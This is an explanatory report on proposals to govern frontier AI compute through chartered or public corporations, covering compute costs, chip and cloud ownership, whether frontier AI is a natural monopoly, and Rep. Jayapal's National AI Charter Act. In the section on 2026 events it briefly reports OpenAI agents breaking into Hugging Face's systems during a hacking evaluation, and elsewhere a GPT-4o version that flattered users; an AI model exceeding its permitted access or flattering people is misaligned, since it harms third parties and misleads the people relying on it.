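# Governing frontier AI compute through chartered or public-interest corporations

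## What would it mean to put frontier AI compute under a chartered corporation?

Chartered-corporation proposals for artificial intelligence would transfer control of the largest AI computing clusters, or of the most capable AI models, from ordinary private companies to corporations that hold a public charter. A charter is the legal document that creates a corporation or permits it to operate. A government can attach conditions to it, such as what the corporation may own, who sits on its board, what it may charge, and when it must stop. Some proposals would leave today's AI companies in private hands but require each to obtain a charter. Others would create a state-owned corporation, or would authorise a single project to build the most advanced models and forbid anyone else from trying to build them. As of December 2026, no such corporation operated at the frontier of AI, and no law had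 created one.

### Compute, and why frontier models need so much of it

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. It also means the amount of calculation the chips perform. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. In the simplest designs, each fragment of text (a "token") requires a few operations per weight, and a common rule of thumb puts the total at 6 × N × D operations for N weights and D tokens. Training a model with a trillion weights on ten trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations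 a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need almost 5,000 years, while a hundred thousand wired together would need about seventeen days.

Developers pay for this because the results are fairly predictable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the past decade's progress to larger training runs and notes that general performance improves predictably with compute. Training costs grow too, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives projections in which the leading training run costs $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, while the price of the cluster it runs on rises from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion.

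Running a finished model also takes compute, and more users require more of it. OpenAI served around a billion people in 2025 and split its compute about evenly between serving them and doing research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Its computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more per watt.

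Compute also interests regulators because chips can't be copied the way datasets, algorithms and trained models can. A big cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide, its owner can shut users out, and an inspector can count what is inside. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on those three properties and on the small number of firms in the supply chain. They also list weaknesses in the approach: better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, small specialised models can be dangerous without much compute, and whoever controls the chips may end up with too much power. Proposals for chartered bodies face that last problem directly.

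### Who makes the chips and who owns them

The supply chain begins with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells commercially.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads the next step, fabrication, which means making chips to other firms' designs. It held a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all types of chips, including phone chips. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher, since it makes them for both Nvidia and Google.

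Nvidia leads in chip design and supplies over 60% of all AI computing power. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, supply most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a brief summary of Epoch AI's data. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Of that data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscalers", the giant companies that build and rent out data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, which means it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of what it sold. A chartered body that owned every large cluster in the country would still pay that margin, unless its powers extended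 up the supply chain.

The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which *AI Chip Owners* defines as the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of their peak 8-bit speed to that of an H100. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These figures are estimates from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out some owners.

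Some model developers, at the end of the chain, use compute they don't own. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges around OpenAI's and DeepMind's figures overlap so much that either could have used the most. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

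This split makes a charter hard to draft. A law that chartered only the developers would bring two of the best-known frontier companies under public terms, but almost none of the machines they depend on. Chartering the owners of compute would cover Google and Amazon, but also a lot of hardware that has nothing to do with frontier models, such as the AI chips Google and Meta use to rank posts and pick advertisements. The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of some 16 million operating worldwide in the reference scenario of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so well over half of the world's AI compute was used for something else.

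Private money pays for most of the expansion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The Financial Times put the total at $207 billion, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Almost all of the difference comes from Amazon's total, in which Fitzgerald includes finance leases. For all of 2026, the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) gives the same totals for Amazon and Microsoft. Some of this money goes to warehouses and other things besides AI.

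The spending left Amazon, Google and Meta with negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and Google alone had signed future purchase commitments of $924 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Any public body that replaced these companies would need similar amounts of capital every year and would have to honour or break their contracts. A body that only supervised them would not need that capital or take over the contracts.

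The United States and China have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier AI compute. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. An American charter would therefore cover most of the world's frontier compute, while a European one would cover very little.

### What a charter is

Every company has a charter of some kind, but until the nineteenth century a corporation usually needed a special act to get one. A king or legislature granted a charter to one named company for one stated purpose, such as running a bank, building a canal or trading with India, often for a fixed number of years and sometimes with a monopoly. American states then passed general incorporation laws, which let founders create a corporation for any lawful business by submitting a form and paying a fee, without an official judging whether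 the public needs it.

Today's AI companies are formed under laws of that general sort. Anthropic and some others chose to incorporate as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

Bank chartering is still closer to the old practice. The founders of an American national bank apply to a federal regulator, which examines their plans, capital and fitness before granting a charter, then supervises the bank and can revoke the charter. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, used this model for her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a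 new federal authority would charter the smaller ones. Requiring Congress to approve the large companies would come close to bringing back the special act.

A company that needs a conditional charter must show in advance that it meets the charter's terms, and it can lose the right to operate if it later breaks them. Under ordinary regulation, a company may act until a regulator or a court stops it, and a fine usually leaves it in business.

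### Three forms of chartered body

Proposals differ mainly over who owns the body and whether it may have rivals.

| Form | Who owns it | Who appoints its directors | Are rivals allowed? | Who sets prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing private firms under charter | Private shareholders | Shareholders, apart from any seats that the charter reserves for others | Yes, if they hold charters too | The market, unless the charter adds a cap |
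| Publicly owned corporation | The state | The government, often with the legislature's consent | The founding statute decides | The corporation's board or the statute, usually with the aim of covering costs |
| One authorised project | Governments, private investors or both | The owners or member governments, under the founding law or treaty | No | The project or its regulator, since no competitor's price exists |

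Jayapal's framework belongs in the top row. It would leave shareholders owning the companies and reserve board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The usual American example of a publicly owned corporation is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that Congress created in 1933. Writers who favour a single international project often cite Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built a shared satellite network from 1964.

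Real proposals do not always fit one row, because ownership and monopoly are separate choices. A state-owned corporation can compete with private firms, and a private firm can hold a legal monopoly. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to pool their chips, researchers and data in one multinational partnership. The partnership would resemble a single authorised project, but it would compete with the American and Chinese laboratories without shutting down any developer. They also argue that frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more), because training costs are huge and fixed while serving each additional user costs little. If that is right, a system of several chartered firms might drift towards one firm even if its designers intended otherwise.

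A small government shareholding is none of the three. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends a passive form, in which the state would hold shares through a separate fund with little or no vote. The public would get a share of the profits, but control of the compute would not change.

### What proponents want from it

Supporters want a charter to make frontier AI safer, curb the power of the few companies that build it, and share the money it earns. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026) addresses all three aims with federal testing before release, the separation of AI companies from the big technology platforms, and direct payouts to all Americans. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection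 agency, endorsed the framework. She argued in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that AI companies should have to meet public terms before they do business, as banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to.

The aims of improving safety and preventing concentrated power can conflict, and it is hard to see how one charter could fully satisfy both. People who worry most about safety have good reason to prefer a single builder, because it would have nobody to race and inspectors would have fewer sites to guard. People who worry most about concentrated power will want several builders, so that customers, staff and governments can turn to another if one behaves badly.

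Sharing the gains adds a further complication, because a government that relies partly on AI dividends benefits when AI companies earn more and may hesitate to order an expensive pause. Kalash, who supports limited public stakes, concedes that a state that owns part of a company may become less willing to investigate it or break it up. A chartered body also faces a trade-off between sharing its gains through low prices, which help those who buy compute, and earning high profits that it pays out to everyone, since money it forgoes by charging less can't also be paid out.

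### Why the idea gained attention in 2026

Events at the laboratories first raised alarm about safety. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested for their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories and for coordination on the speed of development, first across the industry and then among governments. He did not ask for a charter, but Jayapal drew on the mood at a hearing that month. She said that even chief executives now feared human extinction, and announced her plan for a federal charter, as News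 India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI* reports.

Talk of public ownership grew over the same months for more commercial reasons. Kalash wrote in July that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving a 5% stake to the American government, which had already taken shares in the chipmaker Intel. He suspects that companies may find such a stake cheaper than alternatives such as antitrust action and forced separation.

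At the end of November 2026, Jayapal had not yet introduced her framework as a bill, and it did not yet define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on catastrophic risk, was awaiting a committee hearing in mid-September. That bill would require developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, but it would not charter any companies.

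Governments already own some AI compute. Abecassis and colleagues count 24,000 AI chips in Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter. If each is equivalent to one H100, OpenAI was using about seventy times that much compute at the end of 2025.

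## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Governments usually justify utility-style charters by claiming that an industry is a natural monopoly. In such an industry, competition wastes money, and the public may do better with a single supplier and a commission that controls its prices. Abecassis and colleagues think frontier AI tends toward natural monopoly. If they are wrong, a charter needs another justification, and a charter that limited the number of firms could destroy competition that was working.

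### The definition, and why nearly all software meets it

Economists define natural monopoly through total cost. Write C(q) for the lowest cost of producing a quantity q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however one divides total demand into q1 and q2,

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

Economists call a cost function subadditive when one firm can produce the total output more cheaply than two or more firms could. The simplest case is a firm that pays a large one-off cost F and then a constant cost c for each unit, so that C(q) = F + cq. Two firms splitting the same output would pay F twice, so one firm is always cheaper.

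Suppose, purely as an illustration, that training a model costs $5 billion and running it costs $1 per unit of service.

| Units sold | Total cost, one firm | Average cost, one firm | Total cost, two equal firms | Average cost, two equal firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | $25 billion | $1.25 | $30 billion | $1.50 | 20% |
| 200 billion | $205 billion | $1.025 | $210 billion | $1.05 | 2.4% |

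Both rows pass the strict test, and the second firm wastes the same $5 billion in each. But the waste as a share of the total bill is F/(F + cQ), where Q is total sales, so the share shrinks towards zero as the market grows. When the share is 2.4%, even a small improvement in quality or efficiency from having a rival would cover the cost of the second training run.

Pricing is a separate problem, because two firms with identical products will undercut each other until the price is close to $1, where neither recovers its $5 billion. Eventually one leaves the market and the other raises its price. *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (McNish, 2026) explains that antitrust law can do little about this, because American law punishes anticompetitive conduct and a firm that controls a natural monopoly can beat its rivals without it.

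McNish also thinks the textbook definition is far too broad, because almost all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. He would add four conditions to the cost test: rival products must differ little, the asset must be separable from the competitive parts of the business, it must have looked like a natural monopoly for long enough, and regulating it must serve a social purpose. He applies the test to individual assets or services, such as Google's index of the web, rather than to whole companies.

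### The case that AI tends towards one supplier

Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) argued that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are high and network effects are strong. A product has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. A developer pays for training once and then answers each query cheaply, so its average cost per query falls as queries increase. The first firm in a market also collects customer data before its rivals do. It can use that data to improve the product and attract more customers, who supply more data. Narechania proposes the kind of rate and service regulation that railways and telephone networks faced.

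He was writing before ChatGPT, about machine learning in general. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied the idea to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and concluded that the most capable "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services built on OpenAI's models, together took about 69% of global spending on generative AI.

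A year later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) were less sure. By then, sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. *Concentrating Intelligence* kept their cost argument but made its conclusion conditional. Spending on training compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. As a rough formula, if all developers together earn M above their running costs and each must spend F to stay at the frontier, at most M/F of them can survive. If F triples, M must also triple to support the same number of developers. Korinek and Vipra expected the market to grow, but did not claim to know whether it would grow faster than the cost of staying at the frontier.

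A fiercely competitive market can end up with one or two firms. Digital platforms in the early 2000s went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses, until the losses became unsustainable and a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that, according to many observers, the leading AI laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. Such a price war could reflect healthy competition or the undercutting that comes before most firms leave the market.

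Crane (2024), an antitrust scholar, goes further and expects AI to scale so easily that a few enormous firms remain and regulation largely replaces antitrust. But he doubts that regulators would set prices from a firm's costs. He thinks they are more likely to regulate the AI's objectives directly, for instance by requiring it to maximise social welfare. If he is right, a utility charter's price rules could be the wrong remedy even if the natural monopoly argument for the charter is sound.

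### Are training costs a barrier?

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) try to answer three arguments that frontier AI is a natural monopoly: high fixed and low marginal costs, network effects from user data, and the small number of firms already at the frontier.

On costs, they say the cost of training should be compared with the size of the market. GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion to train. Serving OpenAI's users costs perhaps $5 billion, and the company was on course for more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. An entrant that can spend $6 billion to earn $13 billion isn't shut out. But the first two figures are loose estimates, and even at face value they imply that F/(F + cQ) is one sixth, or 17%, close to the value for the small market in the table.

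The real share is probably higher, because a developer must pay for experiments, failed runs and researchers' salaries, as well as the training run, before it has any customers. Serving users takes about half of OpenAI's compute. If the other half doesn't depend on the number of users, splitting the same users between two such developers would raise the total compute bill by 50%.

Goldstein and Salib have a better answer to this than the comparison with revenue. Leading experts disagree about how to improve AI, so rival laboratories try different approaches, most of which fail. A single laboratory would try fewer approaches. The subadditivity formula leaves out this benefit of competition because it compares only the cost of making a fixed product. Goldstein and Salib accept that one firm might eventually serve the market at lower cost, but argue that the innovation is worth more than the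 duplicated spending.

They also argue that a firm can follow the leaders cheaply, for two reasons. First, better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability about every eight months. Second, performance follows a power law in training compute, so a developer has to multiply its compute many times over for a modest gain, and a follower with much less compute performs only modestly worse. If a model's prediction error falls with compute raised to the power 0.05, roughly the exponent in early research at OpenAI, then a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only 12% higher. That difference can still affect whether a model completes a difficult task, so the follower's product may be worth much less to some customers.

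Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4, and V3 performed far better. Goldstein and Salib describe this as a tenth of the cost one year later, but by their own figures it was about a twentieth, and the two releases were 21 months apart. Critics objected that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about $5 million.

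But the follower's bill grows along with the leader's. Epoch AI, whose researchers produced the eight-month estimate for falling costs, has also estimated that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. A developer that stays eight months behind therefore pays half of what the leader paid eight months ago, which is a quarter of what the leader pays now. On the projections of Abecassis and colleagues, a quarter of the leader's bill is about $275 million in 2026 and $1.65 billion in 2028. Although the follower always pays much less than the leader, fewer firms can afford to follow unless revenue keeps up with the rising cost.

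Many followers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for free, so the money for training has to come from elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra say Meta could afford to do this with its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. Goldstein and Salib say open-weight models consistently match what the frontier offered six months earlier. Their example fits, since V3 arrived about seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they compare it with. But both models date from 2024, as does the magazine article they cite for the six-month figure, so this is weak evidence about the gap in late 2026.

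Open-weight models that trail the leader by six months still limit what it can charge. The leader can ask monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do, and only for a short time. This limit depends on governments allowing open release, and Korinek and Vipra warn that open release may stop being feasible if models become dangerous enough. A charter meant to regulate a monopoly could create one if it banned unlicensed open-weight models, because the ban would remove the competitors on which Goldstein and Salib's argument depends.

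### Does user data protect the leader?

The data argument for natural monopoly has weakened more than the cost argument. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human writing, so conversations with millions of users looked like a valuable private supply. Since then, Goldstein and Salib argue, most progress has come from reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model hard problems whose answers a computer can check, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts the weights to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress is limited by the supply of good problems and of virtual environments to practise in, both of which engineers build.

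User data can even make a model worse when developers train too heavily on people's preferences. Goldstein and Salib see a sign of this in OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. They concede that user data could matter again for physical trades. A model learning an electrician's work might have to watch through a camera and direct a person's hands.

Korinek and Vipra had already reached a similar view. They think user data helps but is not the main source of better quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can favour the firm that is behind, if each extra batch adds sufficiently less than the one before. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), an article from the Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets, also calls fears of a data-driven monopoly overstated.

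Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop that Goldstein and Salib do not answer. AI models help to build their successors, and Google said in 2024 that AI already generated more than a quarter of its new code. The laboratory with the best internal model may therefore improve fastest, pull further ahead, and improve faster still. Whether this happens depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. If it did happen, rivals' ability to follow the leader cheaply would protect customers much less, because six months of accelerated progress could put the leader out of reach. This looks like the most serious argument for a single winner, and it does not depend on the kind of cost curves found in railways or power grids.

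### The same few firms, in a changing order

Few companies build frontier models, but the leader among them has changed several times. Korinek and Vipra tracked the lead on the LMSYS leaderboard, which computes chess-style ratings from users' choices between two models' answers. Anthropic briefly led in March 2024. Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI in early August, and OpenAI soon regained first place with an update. By November, only 54 points separated the best models of the top four laboratories. A model with a lead of Δ points has a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), so the first-placed model would beat the fourth in only 57.7% of comparisons. Goldstein and Salib (2026) say that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model within the past two or three years.

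Prices also fell quickly. OpenAI reduced the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in the twenty months after GPT-4's release, according to Korinek and Vipra. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million tokens of input and that GPT-5, a better model, cost $1.25 when it appeared in August 2025. They date o3 to January 2025, but OpenAI released it in April, so the eightfold drop took about four months. Prices per token probably exaggerate the saving on a finished task, because models that reason at length produce more tokens. A monopolist whose costs were falling sharply would also lower its prices somewhat, so the thin margins that Korinek and Vipra reported are better evidence of competition than the price cuts.

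New firms have reached the frontier. In 2017, Google looked like the obvious future monopolist. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and already had the computers and the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have since overtaken it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within seventeen months it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this to show that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, but very few people can spend that much. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on investment from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The four laboratories that led the table in November 2024 are also the four on Goldstein and Salib's 2026 list, which includes xAI only as a "maybe".

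The leading AI developers are a small, stable group whose ranking keeps changing. This fits a natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few firms, better than a natural monopoly. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a summary of a later interview with Narechania, uses the term "natural oligopoly" but leaves open whether large models are heading for monopoly or oligopoly. Differences between products help several firms survive. Some users prefer Claude's manner or the code it writes, others prefer ChatGPT, and Goldstein and Salib expect many to pay for both. Frontier models meet the economies of scale criterion in McNish's longer test. They fail the tenure criterion because no developer has held the market alone for long, and it is doubtful whether they meet the criterion of product similarity.

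Goldstein and Salib think this degree of concentration may be close to ideal. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that firms innovate most when competition is strong enough to push them but leaves enough profit to reward them. Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would do harm even if AI did become a natural monopoly, because officials would have to decide in advance what a good model looks like. That is a reasonable worry about a technology that changes every few months. But the theory doesn't specify how many firms are best, and Goldstein and Salib offer no measurement showing that AI is near the level of competition that most encourages innovation.

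### Chips, cloud and models

Everything so far concerns models. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find concentration within and across several layers of the AI supply chain. Goldstein and Salib deliberately exclude the other layers, but agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models do.

Chips come closest to the textbook natural monopoly. A designer spends heavily on research and then sells copies, so costs take the same F + cq form. In early 2024, Wells Fargo put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%. Epoch AI's more recent figure of just over 60% also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the two can't be compared directly. Those in-house chips show that a large enough customer can enter the market. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% is good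 evidence of market power but weaker evidence of natural monopoly, because it may come from a technical lead, a shortage of manufacturing capacity, or CUDA, the Nvidia software that customers' programs run on. A utility charter suits a lasting cost advantage but would be a poor response to a temporary shortage.

Fabrication is different again because factories have limited capacity. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a ping-pong ball factory. A plant that can supply the whole world should have no rival, but once it reaches capacity, a competitor may be able to build the next plant more cheaply than the first plant's owner. TSMC already runs many plants, so its advantage more likely comes from accumulated know-how than from the size of any one plant. Goldstein and Salib apply the ping-pong example to AI models, where it works less well. A trained model has no fixed capacity, since its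 owner can copy the weights onto as many machines as it can get.

Cloud computing is the weakest candidate of the three for a natural monopoly, because each machine can handle only so much work. Chips account for much of a data centre's cost, and twice as many chips cost roughly twice as much, so a very large firm saves little by growing further. Five hyperscalers share most of the world's AI compute, and none has driven out the rest. A small country, however, may have only enough demand for one frontier cluster, in which case clusters are a natural monopoly there even if they are not in the United States.

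Cloud and chip firms could dominate AI even if models are not a natural monopoly. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* warns that they might do so by signing exclusive contracts, tying products together, or refusing to supply rivals. Korinek and Vipra had similar worries in 2024, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also building competing models. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft, and by the end of 2025 it was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave. Where an AI company does depend on a scarce asset, McNish's approach would put that asset under public rules, but not the company itself.

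### Few builders by choice

A government might want few frontier developers even if the market could support many, because developers racing each other have reasons to neglect safety. Korinek and Vipra accept that competition, and the low prices it brings, may have to give way if AI becomes seriously dangerous. Goldstein and Salib sympathise with the concern but call it "orthogonal" to market power and leave it out of their analysis.

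A monopoly created for safety would need price regulation as much as a natural one, since its customers would have no other supplier. It would also need much more enforcement, because a natural monopoly's low costs keep rivals out, while a government that authorised a single builder would have to stop firms that could enter at a profit. If the cost of a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a model that costs $1.1 billion to train in 2026 will cost about $140 million to train two years later, and many more companies will be able to afford it.

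## What would a charter demand of existing AI companies?

Representative Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would apply to every AI company doing business in the United States, whether or not the industry is a natural monopoly. Her office argues that AI harms can spread too fast for regulators to deal with them afterwards, and that fines don't repair the damage or deter further offences.

Jayapal released the plan on 1 October 2026, and at the start of December it was still a framework, not a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities fall short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need and the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. Common Dreams notes that President Trump has publicly opposed legislative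 restrictions on the AI industry. A charter law therefore has little chance before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

The charter proposal also competes with other ideas for regulating AI. Dayen (2026) writes in *Organized Money* that the ideas circulating in Congress that October ranged from a ban on superintelligence to self-regulation like that in banking. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

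### Who would need a charter, and from whom

The new National AI Charter Authority would charter the companies too small to need approval from Congress, enforce compliance, and run federal testing. Charter fees would fund it, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The $1 billion threshold for a vote in Congress is low for this industry. Several hundred private AI start-ups worldwide had passed it by 2025, and a company can cross it in a single funding round. The law would need a rule for companies that cross the threshold after the Authority has chartered them. Otherwise, Congress would have to vote individually on many companies unfamiliar to most of its members.

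The missing definition of "AI company" matters even more. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to read X-rays might need a charter, and so might a bank that trains its own fraud detector. The question is critical for the bank because the framework forbids chartered AI companies to own banks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) raised the problem of breadth in a different plan, Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. That bill covers businesses connected with data centres, AI services or advanced robotics, so it would reach Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company could get around a narrower definition by moving its models into an affiliate that falls outside it.

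Compliance would burden small companies most. A charter that cost $5 million a year to meet would take 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million, but 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion. Banking offers some evidence on whether such costs keep newcomers out. Americans founded more than a hundred banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis and almost none in the years after it, and many bankers blamed new regulation. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) estimates that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without the new regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because the paper studied tighter rules in an industry that already had charters, and Jayapal would impose charters on an industry that has never had them.

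Case-by-case approval would also give politicians leverage over the companies. A member of Congress could trade a vote for a data centre in the district, or threaten a developer whose chatbot had embarrassed the party. In the early nineteenth century, when opening a bank required a special act of the legislature, applicants with political connections tended to get one. New York's free banking law of 1838 ended this by letting anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank, and Congress copied the idea when it created national banks in 1863. National bank charters have had no end date since 1927. Much of the design of the bank charter that Jayapal takes as her model therefore comes from an effort to remove legislators from the decision, but her framework would have them decide on the largest companies' charters every ten years.

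### What a chartered company could own

Under Rep. Jayapal's proposal, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. She wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that when she was asked on 1 December whether Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, would have to choose one and sell the other, she said it would. The title refers to the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks from investment banks. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

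Besides that split, the framework would bar chartered companies from search and social media, and from owning businesses in sectors that include retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. It would also ban interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals. Companies that used their dominance to suppress competitors could face further separation orders. On a plain reading, most of the big AI companies would break several of these rules.

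| Company | AI infrastructure | AI systems | Other business on the barred list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS data centres, its own chips | Nova models | Online retail |
| Google | Google Cloud, its own chips | Gemini models | Search, YouTube |
| Microsoft | Azure data centres | Copilot and its own models | Bing, LinkedIn |
| Meta | Its own data centres | The models behind Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram |
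| SpaceXAI | Its own data centres | Grok models | The social network X |
| OpenAI | Very little, since it rents | GPT models | None, unless a chatbot's web search counts |
| Anthropic | Very little, since it rents | Claude models | None, unless a chatbot's web search counts |

Google might have to split into three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep roughly their present shape, but the rule on cross-shareholdings would probably force out some of their biggest backers (Microsoft for OpenAI, Amazon and Google for Anthropic). Amazon's position depends on the missing definition of an AI company. If owning AI infrastructure is enough to qualify, AWS could not stay in the same group as Amazon's retail business, even if Amazon sold the Nova models.

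Jayapal proposed something similar in 2021. Her Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have let the government sue the four largest technology firms to make them sell businesses that created a conflict of interest. The Seattle Times' *Break up Amazon?* reports that Amazon's executives said breaking up or regulating its platforms would hurt consumers and small businesses. The bill cleared the House Judiciary Committee but did not become law. It would have required the government to win a lawsuit before forcing a sale. A charter would shift the burden to the company, which would have no right to operate until it had separated.

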